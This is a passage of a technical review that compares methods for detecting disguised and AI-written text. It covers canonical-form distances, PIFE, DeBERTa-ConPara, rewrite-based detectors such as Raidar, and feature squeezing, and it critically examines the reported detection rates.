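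The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes similar results for sentences. In one set of experiments, misspellings harmed BERT's performance more than adding or removing whole words, although a missing word is more likely to change the meaning. In another, even a low rate of misspellings reduced BERT's performance on a sentence-similarity test.

Shill and Nandi report similar results. One of the attacks they tested misspells words and another alters numbers. Each changed about 1% of the words, but the misspelt documents had an average cosine of 0.994 to their originals, and the documents with altered numbers had 0.997. The difference is small, but a measure of meaning should place the misspelt documents closer to their originals, since a wrong number changes what a document claims and a typo does not. Shill and Nandi left look-alike characters, invisible characters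 and extra spaces out of this comparison because the scores would depend on the tokeniser instead of the meaning.

Encoders also react differently to the same altered text. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) shuffled the inner letters of every word and estimated how many dimensions a text's embeddings occupy. The estimate hardly changed for RoBERTa but rose for the language models Gemma and Qwen. According to *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), the cosine also depends on which encoder layer supplies the vectors and on the method used to combine them into one.

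A large shift does not show that a classifier will make mistakes. *CharBERT* (2020) used cosines to measure how far character noise moved the word vectors of three models. The average shift was 0.061 for BERT, 0.041 for a BERT trained on noisy text and 0.099 for CharBERT, which reads characters as well as tokens. CharBERT was still the most robust of the three.

None of these experiments measured the cosine between a whole disguised document and its canonical form, which is the number a perturbation-magnitude feature would use. Their results make a low value likely for many disguises that preserve the meaning. A low cosine could still help a classifier, because the encoder's failure to match the two versions is a sign that something altered the text. But for disguises that a normaliser can reverse, edit distance provides much the same signal with a tiny fraction of the computation.

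The cosine's second weakness is that it changes little even when someone rewrites a text. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) had language models polish human texts to different degrees and compared the results with the originals. The table shows the averages for GPT-4o.

| Degree of polishing | Cosine | Edit distance, normalised | Jaccard distance (1 − index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely minor | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
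| Minor | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Slightly major | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Major | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Edit distance more than quadruples from the first row to the last, while the cosine falls by only 0.05. A measure of meaning should change little here, since polishing is not supposed to change the meaning, but so small a change leaves little room for a threshold. *SnapJudge* (2026) uses the cosine distance to measure how heavily an AI system has edited a text, and has to rescale a narrow range, counting distances below 0.03 as no editing and distances above 0.15 as complete editing. The range differs between studies. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), the average cosine between original and edited peer reviews fell from 0.984 for the lightest editing to 0.680 for the heaviest.

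The cosine also doesn't reliably distinguish valid word replacements from invalid ones. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) compared sentences before and after each kind of replacement. The average cosines sometimes differed, but the individual values overlapped too much for any single threshold to separate the two kinds.

### The canonical form and the unseen original

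A defender wants to know how much the attacker changed, which is the distance between the attacked text x and the original text s. But the defender never sees s, and can only measure the distance between x and N(x). For edit distance, the two are related by

$$L(x,s)\le L(x,N(x))+L(N(x),s)$$

because one way of turning x into s is to go through N(x). If the normaliser restores the original exactly, the last term is zero and the defender measures everything the attacker did. If the normaliser changes nothing, the middle term is zero and the attacker's changes are all in the last term, which the defender cannot measure.

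Shill and Nandi had the originals, so they could measure how similar each attacked text was to its original before and after cleaning. The table gives the average share of three-character sequences the two had in common, the percentage of documents that matched the original exactly after cleaning and, where they report it, the embedding cosine between the attacked text and the original.

| Attack | Similarity before cleaning | Similarity after cleaning | Exact match | Cosine before cleaning |
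|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97% | – |
| Look-alikes | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31% | – |
| Paraphrase | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0% | 0.874 |
| Synonyms | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0% | 0.917 |
| Extra spaces | 0.930 | 0.929 | 0% | – |
| Changed capitals | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0% | 1.000 |
| Altered numbers | 0.979 | 0.979 | 47% | 0.997 |
| Deleted articles | 0.987 | 0.987 | 3% | 0.991 |
| Misspellings | 0.991 | 0.991 | 22% | 0.994 |

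Cleaning visibly affects only the zero-width character and look-alike attacks. Extra spaces remain because this version did not collapse whitespace. The exact matches for numbers, articles and misspellings are documents that contained nothing for the attack to change.

Shill and Nandi do not report the distance between an attacked text and its cleaned version, so it has to be inferred. For zero-width characters, the distance must be close to the maximum, because the cleaned text is nearly identical to the original, and the original shares no three-character sequences with the attacked text. For synonyms and paraphrases, it is probably close to zero, however much the attacker changed.

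Cleaning should leave synonym substitutions unchanged because its rules act only on unusual characters, and ordinary synonyms contain none. The equal similarities before and after cleaning do not prove this, since two texts can be equally far from a third without being alike. The 97% in the first row is better evidence. Once the zero-width characters are gone, a document matches its original only if the other rules leave the original unchanged, so about 97% of the unaltered documents were already in canonical form. Replacing "free" with "complimentary" in such a document would leave it in canonical form.

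A paraphrase that replaces half of a document's three-character sequences is still identical to its own canonical form, so its measured distance is zero, like the original's, whereas four French accents produce a large distance. Adding more measures doesn't help, because they would all compare the paraphrase with an identical text. Only a different normaliser could help, such as a rewriter that replaces unusual words with common ones, but it would also increase the distance for many benign texts.

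### One distance or a count for each rule

A rule-based normaliser can record how often each rule changed something. It records two look-alikes and no accents for the spam line, and no look-alikes and four accents for the innocent line. Edit distance reduces these records to 2 and 4, which wrongly ranks the innocent line as more suspicious than the spam line. A classifier that receives the separate counts can learn to give look-alikes a high weight and accents none. Collecting the counts adds almost no computation, because the program does it while it normalises the text.

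Separate counts also show how an attacker spread the edits. *MixDetect* (2026), a detector of AI-edited text, defines the overall amount of editing as scope (how much of the text was edited) times intensity (how heavily), so fully rewriting a tenth of a text can give the same product as lightly editing all of it. Similarly, ten look-alike letters in one long word give the same edit distance as one in each of ten words. The single word could be a Russian name, but the ten altered words are hard to explain as anything but a disguise. A defender can tell these cases apart by counting the words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters.

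Software security has a similar problem, as attackers publish malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first academic defences compared names by edit distance alone. This works for "crypto" and "crypt", which are one edit apart, but not for "python-nmap" and "nmap-python", which are ten edits apart despite having only 11 characters each. The ConfuGuard system checks separately for swapped parts, alternative spellings, similar meanings and other kinds of confusion.

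Even these checks could not show whether a package with a similar name was malicious. Jiang and colleagues examined 601 packages that an earlier detector had flagged by name but in which it had found no malware, and judged 77% to be harmless. They report reducing false positives from 77% to 13%, and credit information about the packages, such as their maintainers and documentation, rather than a better comparison of names. A text filter may likewise need information about who sent a message or what language the sender normally writes in.

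Counts have practical drawbacks too. They depend on the order of the rules, because a bold mathematical letter counts as a look-alike if the confusables table runs first and as a compatibility character if NFKC does. Each new rule adds a feature, so the developer has to retrain the classifier. Rewriters based on language models have no rules to count, so the defender would have to align x with N(x) and sort the differences into types. Edit distance avoids these complications and still usefully summarises changes that no specific rule covers.

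## Giving the distance to the classifier

Teja and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text, Perturbation-Invariant Feature Engineering (PIFE), that receives both the text and its distance from the canonical form. In its hardest test, which mixed paraphrasing with other sentence-level changes, PIFE caught 82.6% of machine-written texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The same language model, trained on attacked examples but without the distances, caught 48.8%. The 33.8-point gain is surprising because character rules do not change a paraphrase.

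### How PIFE works

PIFE first normalises each incoming text x in several stages. It then compares x with N(x) using the embedding cosine, edit distance L, Jaccard index J, BLEU and word error rate. The results form the discrepancy vector:

$$v_d(x)=\big(\cos,\ L,\ J,\ \text{BLEU},\ \text{WER}\big)$$

The table shows this vector for three short texts, assuming a normaliser made of character rules.

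| Text | Cosine | Edit distance | Jaccard index | BLEU | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim your free prize | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same line with a Cyrillic "е" in "free" and in "prize" | below 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| collect your complimentary award | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier receives the vector together with the token embeddings of the original text, so disguised words still reach it in fragments. The paper gives no equation for combining the two, and the choice matters. A network could reduce the text to a summary vector h(x), append the distances and apply one linear layer:

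$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(a\cdot h(x)+b\cdot v_d(x)+c\big)$$

Here σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are learned weights. In this design, a given set of distances always shifts the score in the same direction, regardless of the text. Alternatively, the network could put the distances in an extra token before the text. Every layer could then use that token to interpret the words, for example by treating strange fragments as the result of a disguise when the distance is large. The paper's wording suggests that PIFE joins the distances at the input.

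Because PIFE trains without attack labels, the developer doesn't need a separate attack detector. However, the network can learn to use the distances in any way that predicts the label, including ways that would be unfair to people whose texts contain unusual characters.

The method's name is confusing, because the distances are not invariant. A feature is invariant to a perturbation if the perturbation does not change its value. The canonical text is invariant when the normaliser reverses the perturbation. The distance is useful only because it changes, as the first two rows of the table show. *PRDetect* (2025) fits the name better. It uses features of syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of sentences, because perturbations hardly change them. In PIFE, only the final verdict could be invariant, if the network learned to use the distances to cancel the effect of the damaged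 tokens, which the design does not guarantee.

### Results by attack

The data come from a 2024 research competition on detecting AI-written news and include 1,087 human-written articles and 14,131 machine-written ones, 1,087 from each of 13 language models. Teja and colleagues used 70% of the articles for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, so the test set has about 109 human-written and 1,413 machine-written articles.

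They first compared seven language models on unaltered articles. ModernBERT did best, with a TPR of 94.3% at 1% FPR, while the others scored between 73.9% and 88.7%. They then trained ModernBERT on attacked articles to obtain the baseline for PIFE, which also uses ModernBERT. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for the baseline and PIFE, in percent.

| Level | Attack | Adversarial training | PIFE |
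|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Deleted characters | 84.3 | 97.6 |
| Character | Inserted characters | 70.5 | 95.5 |
| Character | Swapped characters | 73.5 | 97.9 |
| Character | Look-alikes | 43.5 | 92.1 |
| Character | Invisible characters | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Character | Keyboard typos | 70.0 | 94.8 |
| Character | Punctuation | 96.9 | 99.8 |
| Character | Changed capitals | 75.8 | 97.4 |
| Character | Mixture | 59.3 | 91.2 |
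| Word | Synonyms | 69.6 | 91.5 |
| Word | Antonyms | 71.5 | 95.1 |
| Word | Deleted words | 74.2 | 93.8 |
| Word | Inserted words | 56.1 | 94.5 |
| Word | Reordered words | 62.1 | 93.3 |
| Word | Mixture | 53.3 | 88.7 |
| Sentence | Paraphrase | 51.2 | 85.4 |
| Sentence | Changed tense | 65.4 | 90.1 |
| Sentence | Reordered sentences | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| Sentence | Split sentences | 52.3 | 86.8 |
| Sentence | Merged sentences | 54.0 | 87.1 |
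| Sentence | Mixture | 48.8 | 82.6 |

PIFE beats the baseline on every attack. Leaving out the mixtures, its average advantage is 20 points at the character level, 27 at the word level and 32 at the sentence level. If the gain came from measuring distance, one would expect the opposite order, because a normaliser can reverse far more character changes than sentence changes. The pattern is partly due to the baseline leaving less room for improvement at the character level. PIFE recovers 78% of the texts the baseline missed in the character mixture and 66% in the sentence mixture. The 66% is still a large improvement for texts where the distance should contain little information.

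The sentence mixture is a severe test. Binoculars, which had no training on these articles, detected 85.7% of the unaltered machine-written texts but 0.5% of those in the sentence mixture. In Shill and Nandi's tests, a single automatic paraphrase lowered its score by only six points.

All the scores may be higher than they would be on a new collection of articles. The equal counts suggest that the 13 models and the human journalists covered the same 1,087 headlines. If the random split ignored headlines, almost every test article had other versions of the same story in the training set. This would help both methods, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

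### Where the paraphrase gain could come from

If the normaliser consists of character rules, a paraphrase and an unaltered human article in ordinary characters both have the discrepancy vector (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), so the vector can't help the classifier tell them apart.

Teja and colleagues attribute PIFE's success on paraphrases to the comparison with canonical forms, but they don't report the distances, so readers can't check whether the normaliser changed the paraphrases. The normaliser may do more than repair characters, since the paper calls N(x) the "preprocessed form" of the text, and preprocessing often includes lowercasing, dropping common words or reducing words to their dictionary forms. Such steps would give almost every text a positive distance that reflects the writer's style. That distance could help to identify machine-written text, but it wouldn't measure how much an attacker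 had changed.

Typography could also make the distances differ between human and machine text. If human articles copied from news sites contain curly quotation marks and the paraphraser writes straight ones, a normaliser that straightens quotation marks will give the human articles larger distances. The classifier could then learn to treat a distance of zero as a sign of machine text. This would work on the test set, but an attacker could defeat it by changing the quotation marks.

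The distances might also help indirectly. If they make character attacks easy to recognise, more of the network's training could go towards the wording of paraphrases, but a gain of 34 points seems large for a side effect. The paper gives the mix of training texts for the baseline but not for PIFE, so the gain might also come from differences in training. Random variation between training runs may contribute too.

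To separate these explanations, the developer could train the same network twice on the same texts, once with the real distances and once with every vector fixed at (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). If both versions caught paraphrases equally well, the distances would not be the cause. The paper includes neither this comparison nor a test that removes one measure at a time.

### When "altered" comes to mean "AI"

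Teja and colleagues trained the adversarial-training baseline on original human articles, original machine-written articles and attacked machine-written ones. If they trained PIFE on the same mix, all the deliberately disguised texts were machine-written, and the network could learn that any sign of alteration means "AI".

Bayes' rule shows the effect of a distance d on the odds that a text is machine-written:

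$$\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid d)}{P(\text{human}\mid d)}=\frac{P(d\mid \text{AI})}{P(d\mid \text{human})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}$$

If the developer attacks only machine-written texts, large distances are common among them and rare among human-written ones. For a large distance, the first factor on the right is then large, and the distance alone is strong evidence that the text is machine-written. If the developer attacks both groups in the same way and their distances were similar beforehand, the factor is close to 1. The distance alone then gives almost no information about the label, and the network can use it only to interpret the words.

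PIFE's results are consistent with the shortcut. Under nine of the 21 attacks, it caught a larger share of the altered texts than the original ModernBERT caught of the unaltered ones (94.3%). It caught 99.9% of the texts altered with invisible characters. A method that only undid the disguise should do about as well as on the original text, so the disguise itself probably counted as evidence. The baseline does the same with invisible characters and punctuation, which shows that a network can learn the shortcut from the tokens alone. The additional training texts may instead have made both detectors better in general. The detectors' scores on unaltered text would help to settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

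Human texts also contain unusual characters. For example, a student may copy a quotation with soft hyphens from a PDF, or mix two keyboard layouts. Unless the training data include such human texts, these characters could make PIFE more likely to flag the student's text. Teja and colleagues say they attacked the entire corpus to evaluate robustness, which may include the human articles, but they don't specify whether the human texts used to set each threshold were altered. An evaluation that alters innocent texts in the same way as target texts would show how many people the shortcut harms.

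### A threshold set by one article

With 109 human test articles, a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false positive, because two would be 1.8%. The threshold must therefore lie between the highest and second-highest scores of the human articles. If one of those two articles had been in the training set instead, every figure in the results table could be different.

A threshold chosen this way also gives only a rough estimate of how many other human articles it would flag. If the 109 articles are treated as a random sample, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 5%.

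The paper's results at other thresholds show how much the detection rates depend on a few articles. A 3% limit on false positives allows three, so tightening it to 1% removes only two. For inserted words, this lowers the baseline's detection rate from 83.6% to 56.1%. For the sentence mixture, it lowers the baseline's rate from 60.1% to 48.8% and PIFE's from 88.3% to 82.6%.

PIFE's advantage doesn't depend entirely on this threshold. At 5% FPR, PIFE caught 91.2% of the sentence mixture, compared with 65.4% for the baseline. The AUROC, which uses all the scores, was 0.974 for PIFE and 0.921 for the baseline. The two detectors probably differ on this test set, but the exact size of the 33.8-point gap is uncertain.

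Applying each of the 21 attacks to every human article would add about 2,300 texts. The threshold would then depend less on one score, but the texts would still come from only 109 original articles, so they would provide little information about other writers.

### Missing attacks and replications

Teja and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker has full access to the model. However, the attacks they list are general text changes, such as deleting words or reordering sentences, which an attacker can make without consulting any detector. They report no attack that searches for texts with small distances. They list this as future work, along with tests on language models absent from the training data. They also note that their experiments cover only English and a few kinds of text.

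An attacker who knows the normaliser can submit N(x) instead of x. If a second pass of the normaliser changes nothing, the submitted text has the same discrepancy vector as an unaltered text. Normalising a text disguised with look-alikes also removes the disguise, so the attacker gains nothing, but a paraphrase keeps its new wording.

PIFE appears to have no published replication, and its paper doesn't link to any code. Shill and Nandi discuss the method, but it isn't one of the nine detectors they tested. An independent check would be useful because some of the numbers in the PIFE paper are inconsistent. For instance, it reports a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.880 for ModernBERT on human articles, which imply an F1 score of 0.930, but it gives the F1 score as 0.897.

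### Handcrafted features in DeBERTa-ConPara

*DeBERTa-ConPara* tested a similar way of combining a language model with numeric features, on far more data. Its features describe style, such as sentence length, vocabulary, readability and perplexity under GPT-2. None compares the text with its canonical form, so the results don't show whether distances are useful, but they do show what can go wrong with this kind of combination.

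The researchers calculated 62 features and kept the 30 that shared the most information with the human or AI label in the training data. The network expands these 30 numbers into a vector f′ of the same length as the language model's summary h of the text. It then calculates a gate g between 0 and 1 from both vectors and passes on

$$[\,h;\ g\,f'\,]$$

The gate is a single number, so it strengthens or weakens all the features together. If sentence length is misleading for a particular text but vocabulary is informative, the gate can't weaken sentence length without also weakening vocabulary.

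The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR on RAID's hidden test texts, in percent, with and without this branch of the network.

| Training text | Incoming text | All texts, without branch | All texts, with branch | Poetry, without branch | Poetry, with branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.52 | 87.45 | 87.9 | 38.1 |
| Normalised | Raw | 79.48 | 75.59 | 71.3 | 30.4 |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78 | 93.64 | 91.5 | 83.7 |
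| Raw | Normalised | 96.57 | 94.72 | 94.5 | 82.4 |

The branch lowered overall detection in all four settings, by 0.14 to 7.07 points. These four results are not independent, because each trained model appears in two rows. The overall losses could be due to chance, since they are all smaller than the spread between random seeds. The 49.8-point loss on poetry is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

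The paper suggests that the features mislead the classifier because poems have unusual sentence lengths, punctuation and vocabulary. The results at a looser threshold support a more specific explanation. At 5% FPR, the detector caught 98.5% of the machine-written poems with the branch and 98.6% without it. RAID sets a separate threshold for each kind of writing, so the branch must have given a small group of human poems very high scores. Flagging no more than 1% of human poems then required a threshold above the scores of most machine-written ones. An average over all texts or a test at 5% FPR would have hidden this failure.

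The effect varied elsewhere too. On scientific abstracts in RAID, the branch raised detection in all four settings. Among collections from outside the training data, it lowered TPR at 1% FPR by 23.4 points on SemEval-2024 and by 7.7 points on HC3-SI, a set of translations, summaries and paraphrases. It raised detection on one outside collection, M4GT-Bench, by about three points with either kind of training data.

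The researchers also removed the branch from a trained model and tested it on 20,000 texts. The gap between the model's raw scores for "AI" and "human" changed by 1.751 on average, but the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank the texts, changed by only 0.0001. Setting the features to zero instead leaves the branch's learned constants in place, and these still shift the score gap by 0.172. Setting PIFE's distances to zero would have the same problem, because the network has also learned to interpret an edit distance of zero.

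*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reached a more favourable conclusion. On M4, a collection the team had not used for training, a smaller DeBERTa model with 30 style features achieved 85.9% balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of human and machine-written texts it labelled correctly). BERT without the features achieved 79.6%, but that comparison changes the language model as well as the features. Across five random seeds, the DeBERTa version averaged 83.15%. The earlier detector weighted each feature separately and was trained on about 148,000 texts, compared with 1.55 million in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. Style features may be more useful when a network has fewer examples from which to learn the same patterns.

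### Choosing what the classifier reads

Both N(x) and the distance can be calculated from x, so a classifier that reads the raw text already has the information they contain. Adding them as inputs can still help, because a network with limited training data may not learn to recognise every look-alike from fragments of words. The table compares the options.

| Input | Effect of a disguise that the normaliser reverses | When to use it |
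|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Can change the answer | The training data contain the disguises that attackers will use |
| Canonical text | Cannot change the answer | An existing detector has to work without retraining, or innocent texts often contain unusual characters |
| Canonical text and distance | Can change the answer only through the distance | Disguises are common in target texts and rare in innocent ones |
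| Raw text and distance | Can change the answer through both | The normaliser often damages text, for example by changing real Russian words |
| All three | Can change the answer through the raw text and the distance | The normaliser is a rewriter that sometimes changes the meaning |

For look-alikes and invisible characters, the evidence favours giving the classifier the normalised text. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, the style features gave some protection when the incoming text was raw, probably because the altered characters change measures of vocabulary and repetition. With a model trained on normalised text, the features raised detection of look-alikes from 11.0% to 32.8% and of zero-width spaces from 1.1% to 10.9%. Normalising the incoming text achieved 95.4% without them.

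A defender who also wants to use the disguise as evidence can add a limited penalty for distance to the score of the canonical text:

$$s(x)=g(N(x))+w\cdot\min\big(d(x,N(x)),\,k\big),\qquad w\ge 0$$

Here g is a classifier that reads only canonical text, w is the weight of the distance and k is the largest distance that counts. If a second pass of the normaliser changes nothing, a canonical text has a distance of zero and receives no penalty. An attacker therefore can't lower a canonical text's score by adding a disguise that the normaliser reverses. PIFE doesn't guarantee this, because its network can learn to treat certain distances as signs of human writing.

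The limit k also protects innocent writers. Suppose the system flags scores above 0.5 and the penalty can't exceed 0.1. A letter full of French accents that g scores at 0.05 can reach at most 0.15, while a disguised phishing mail that g scores at 0.45 can cross the threshold. An innocent letter with a score of 0.45 and enough accents would cross it too. The defender should set the threshold using innocent texts that include accents, curly quotation marks and foreign names, or exclude such harmless changes from the distance.

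## Other detectors that compare a text with an altered copy

PIFE compares a text with its canonical form to look for signs that the text was disguised. Other detectors make similar comparisons for different purposes. Some have a language model rewrite the text and use the amount of change as evidence of who wrote it. Others run a classifier on both versions and check whether its output changes.

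### How much a language model changes a text

Mao and colleagues published Raidar, a detector of AI-written text, in 2024. They had found that a language model asked to rewrite a text changes AI-written text less than human writing. Raidar gives the text x to a language model with a prompt such as "Refine this for me please" and compares the result F(x) with x. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rewrite*, give its score as

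$$s(x)=1-d(x,F(x))$$

where d is the normalised edit distance. The score is 1 if the model returns the text unchanged and 0.86 if it makes 140 edits to a text of 1,000 characters without lengthening it. A simple classifier, such as logistic regression, learns from labelled examples which scores indicate AI. A small distance therefore points to AI, even if nobody has tried to disguise the text. The rewrite has no further use, unlike in the defences that pass a cleaned text to the classifier.

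Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-to-Distance*, explain the finding geometrically. They represent each text as a point and assume that everything a language model writes lies on a flat surface within the larger space of texts. Rewriting moves a text to the nearest point on the surface and then adds a random error along it. An AI-written text is already on the surface, so only the error moves it, while a human text also moves the distance to the surface. If that distance is 4 and the error is 3, the human text moves by √(4² + 3²) = 5 and the AI text by 3. If the error is 1, the human text moves by about 4.1 and the AI text by 1, so a rewriter that makes fewer arbitrary changes separates the two groups better.

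This picture is useful, but it is weak evidence because its assumption that human texts lie further from the surface is close to the conclusion it is meant to support. Its distances are also between embeddings, while Raidar counts character edits. Experiments are needed to determine whether the gap exists for a particular rewriter and kind of text.

### When the gap shifts or reverses

Li, Hao and colleagues suggest that legal documents leave less room for rewriting than some other kinds of writing, because their style is rigorous even when people write them. Suppose human product reviews score about 0.65 and AI-written ones 0.80, while human contracts score 0.80 and AI-written ones 0.90. A threshold of 0.75 would work for the reviews but flag most of the human contracts.

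A separate threshold for each kind of text would not make Raidar accurate on all of them. With Llama 3 8B as the rewriter, its AUROC ranged from 0.97 on educational material to 0.38 on code. The value for code is below 0.5, which suggests that the model tended to change AI-written code more than human-written code.

The choice of rewriter can also reverse the result. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) applied Raidar to 2,646 French articles from a pro-Russian influence campaign and 2,385 articles by human journalists. Seven language models rewrote every article with seven different prompts. Five of the models changed the campaign's articles less than the journalists', as expected for AI text, but Gemma changed them more, and Qwen showed no significant difference. There is strong separate evidence that AI wrote campaign articles, since 50 of the campaign's 84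 websites had published traces of prompts or similar slips. A defender therefore has to test a rewriter on labelled texts before treating a small change as a sign of AI.

Averaged over the seven models, the difference between the two collections accounted for only about 2% of the variation between articles. That is enough to compare thousands of articles but not to judge a single article. Each model took an average of 95.5 hours of GPU time, or about ten seconds per rewrite.

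Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025) report a much worse result in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, where a Raidar-like baseline correctly labelled only 53% of New York Times articles and their AI-written counterparts. Labelling everything as AI would have scored 86%, because six language models supplied most of the test texts. The baseline's threshold was the median of the largest edit distances in the training data, which ignores which texts people wrote. The 53% is therefore better evidence against this threshold than against detection by rewriting in general. The baseline also tried to identify the model behind each AI text by finding the candidate whose rewrite was closest. It was right 5% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing at random among the six models.

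### Training the rewriter or the distance

Li, Hao and colleagues tried to widen the gap by training the rewriter, Llama 3 8B, to change human texts as much as possible and AI-written ones as little as possible. Training needs a quantity that varies smoothly, but edit distance changes in whole steps, so they used the model's loss on reproducing its input instead. This loss is low when the model gives an exact copy a high probability. Training lowers it for AI-written texts and raises it for human ones.

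Without a limit, the model could keep raising the loss on human texts until its rewrites became useless. The training therefore skips human texts whose loss is already above a threshold and AI-written texts whose loss is already below it. Skipping these texts raised the average AUROC from 0.856 to 0.901.

The data covered 21 kinds of text, from finance to religion, with 200 human paragraphs of each kind and four AI-written versions of every paragraph. The table compares AUROC on held-out texts from this collection with AUROC on M4, which contains other kinds of text from other language models.

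| Detector | 21 kinds of text | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.671 | 0.641 |
| Raidar with Llama 3 8B | 0.797 | 0.693 |
| Trained rewriter | 0.901 | 0.656 |
| Trained rewriter, fewer trainable parameters | 0.832 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3 8B trained as an ordinary classifier | 0.977 | 0.143 |

The trained rewriter does worse on M4 than the untrained one in Raidar, which suggests that training fitted it too closely to the 21 kinds of text. Training about a quarter as many parameters gives better results than Raidar on both collections. The researchers compared four sizes on M4 itself, so the 0.740 is probably somewhat too high.

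Reversing the ordinary classifier's verdicts would raise its M4 score from 0.143 to 0.857, the best M4 result in the table. It must have learned a difference between the groups that also exists in M4, but in the opposite direction. Text length could be involved, since M4's texts are nearly twice as long on average.

The team also tested an attack in which GPT-3.5 rephrases a text so that a later rewrite will change it heavily. The average score of AI-written texts fell only from 0.861 to 0.839, still well above the 0.698 average for human-written texts. But the attack prompt closely resembles one of the 200 prompts used to produce the training data, so the detector was probably trained on similar texts.

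StyleDecipher, by Li and colleagues, keeps an ordinary rewriter and adds more measures. GPT-3.5 rewrites the text, and a set of decision trees classifies it using the word-sequence overlap, edit distance and embedding cosine between the original and the rewrite. On news, code, essays and restaurant reviews, its four AUROC values average 0.891 (the paper prints 0.893), compared with 0.871 for Raidar. The gain depends on the embeddings, since the average falls to 0.845 when they are replaced with vectors based on word counts. GPT-3.5 also wrote the AI texts, which is probably the most favourable case for a method that relies on a model making few changes to its own writing.

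Zhou and colleagues keep the rewriter unchanged and train the distance. They measure the distance between two texts as

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\left|\frac{\log p(x_1)}{n_1}-\frac{\log p(x_2)}{n_2}\right|$$

where p is the probability that a trainable language model gives to a text and n is the number of tokens. Each fraction is the average log-probability per token, or minus the logarithm of the perplexity. Training adjusts the model so that human texts differ from their rewrites as much as possible compared with AI-written texts. If a human text averages −3.2 and its rewrite −1.4, the distance is 1.8. For an AI-written text at −1.5 with a rewrite at −1.4, it is 0.1.

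This distance no longer counts changes, so two unrelated texts can have a distance of zero if their averages match. The method resembles a trained AI-text detector that uses the rewrite as a reference point, which may help it allow for differences in subject matter.

The learned distance achieved an average AUROC of 0.948 on GPT-3.5's texts from the same 21 kinds of writing, although its training data came from other models or other kinds of text. Raidar scored 0.745, and ImBD, a trained detector that needs no rewriting, scored 0.890. In a second experiment, three newer models rewrote, polished or expanded news articles, encyclopedia texts and stories, using prompts absent from the detector's training data. The learned distance had the highest AUROC in 25 of the 27 combinations of model, task and text type.

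Zhou and colleagues also report higher scores than the trained rewriter's on 20 of the 21 kinds of text. That comparison is less reliable, because they took the rewriter's results from its own paper, which used a different base model. All three improvements over Raidar were measured mainly by AUROC, which doesn't show how many texts each detector would catch at a 1% FPR. Rewriting is also slow, and Li, Hao and colleagues needed 13.5 seconds for a 120-word text.

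### Comparing the classifier's answers

Comparing a classifier's outputs on two versions of an input is an idea from work on images. An attacker can often change the label a classifier gives an image by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), inputs are often unnecessarily detailed, which gives attackers room for such changes. The method removes detail, for example by reducing the number of shades a pixel can have or smoothing neighbouring pixels. If only black and white remain, darkening a pixel from 230 to 200 on a scale of 0 to 255 has no effect, because both values become white.

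Squeezing is a normaliser N for images. The classifier f produces a probability for each label y, and the detector adds up the differences:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(N(x))\rVert_1=\sum_y \left|f_y(x)-f_y(N(x))\right|$$

Suppose a classifier gives an altered digit a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 10% chance of being a 1, and squeezing the image changes these to 20% and 80%. Each probability changes by 0.7, so the total difference is 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. For an unaltered image, the predictions before and after squeezing should be nearly the same.

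*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested feature squeezing against the strongest attacks known at the time. Detection accuracy was 98.8% on handwritten digits and 87.5% on small colour photographs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the attackers detected in the original experiments did not know about the defence.

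*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the same idea to text. Attacks that swap words often choose rare replacements, so the method exchanges rare words for more common ones with similar meanings. If x′ is the result and y is the label the classifier gives to x, the drop in confidence is

$$\Delta(x)=f_y(x)-f_y(x')$$

The detector flags the text as altered if the drop exceeds a threshold, here 0.2. The table uses invented scores to show how this could work in a spam filter.

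| Incoming text | After replacing rare words | Label of incoming text | Confidence before | Confidence after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect your complimentary award today | Collect your free prize today | Legitimate | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Our erudite colleague retires today | Our learned colleague retires today | Legitimate | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Claim your free prize today | Unchanged | Spam | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

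Only the first line exceeds the threshold. The second also contains a rare word, but replacing it hardly affects the prediction. The third line has no drop, and the classifier already labels it as spam. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods with a simpler procedure.

The drop tends to be large because many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the altered text just across the boundary between two labels. Undoing one or two substitutions can then move it back. Unaltered texts can also be near the boundary. Replacing "award" with "prize" may switch a genuine prize notification from "legitimate" to "spam". A large drop therefore shows that the prediction is unstable, but does not show that someone tampered with the text.

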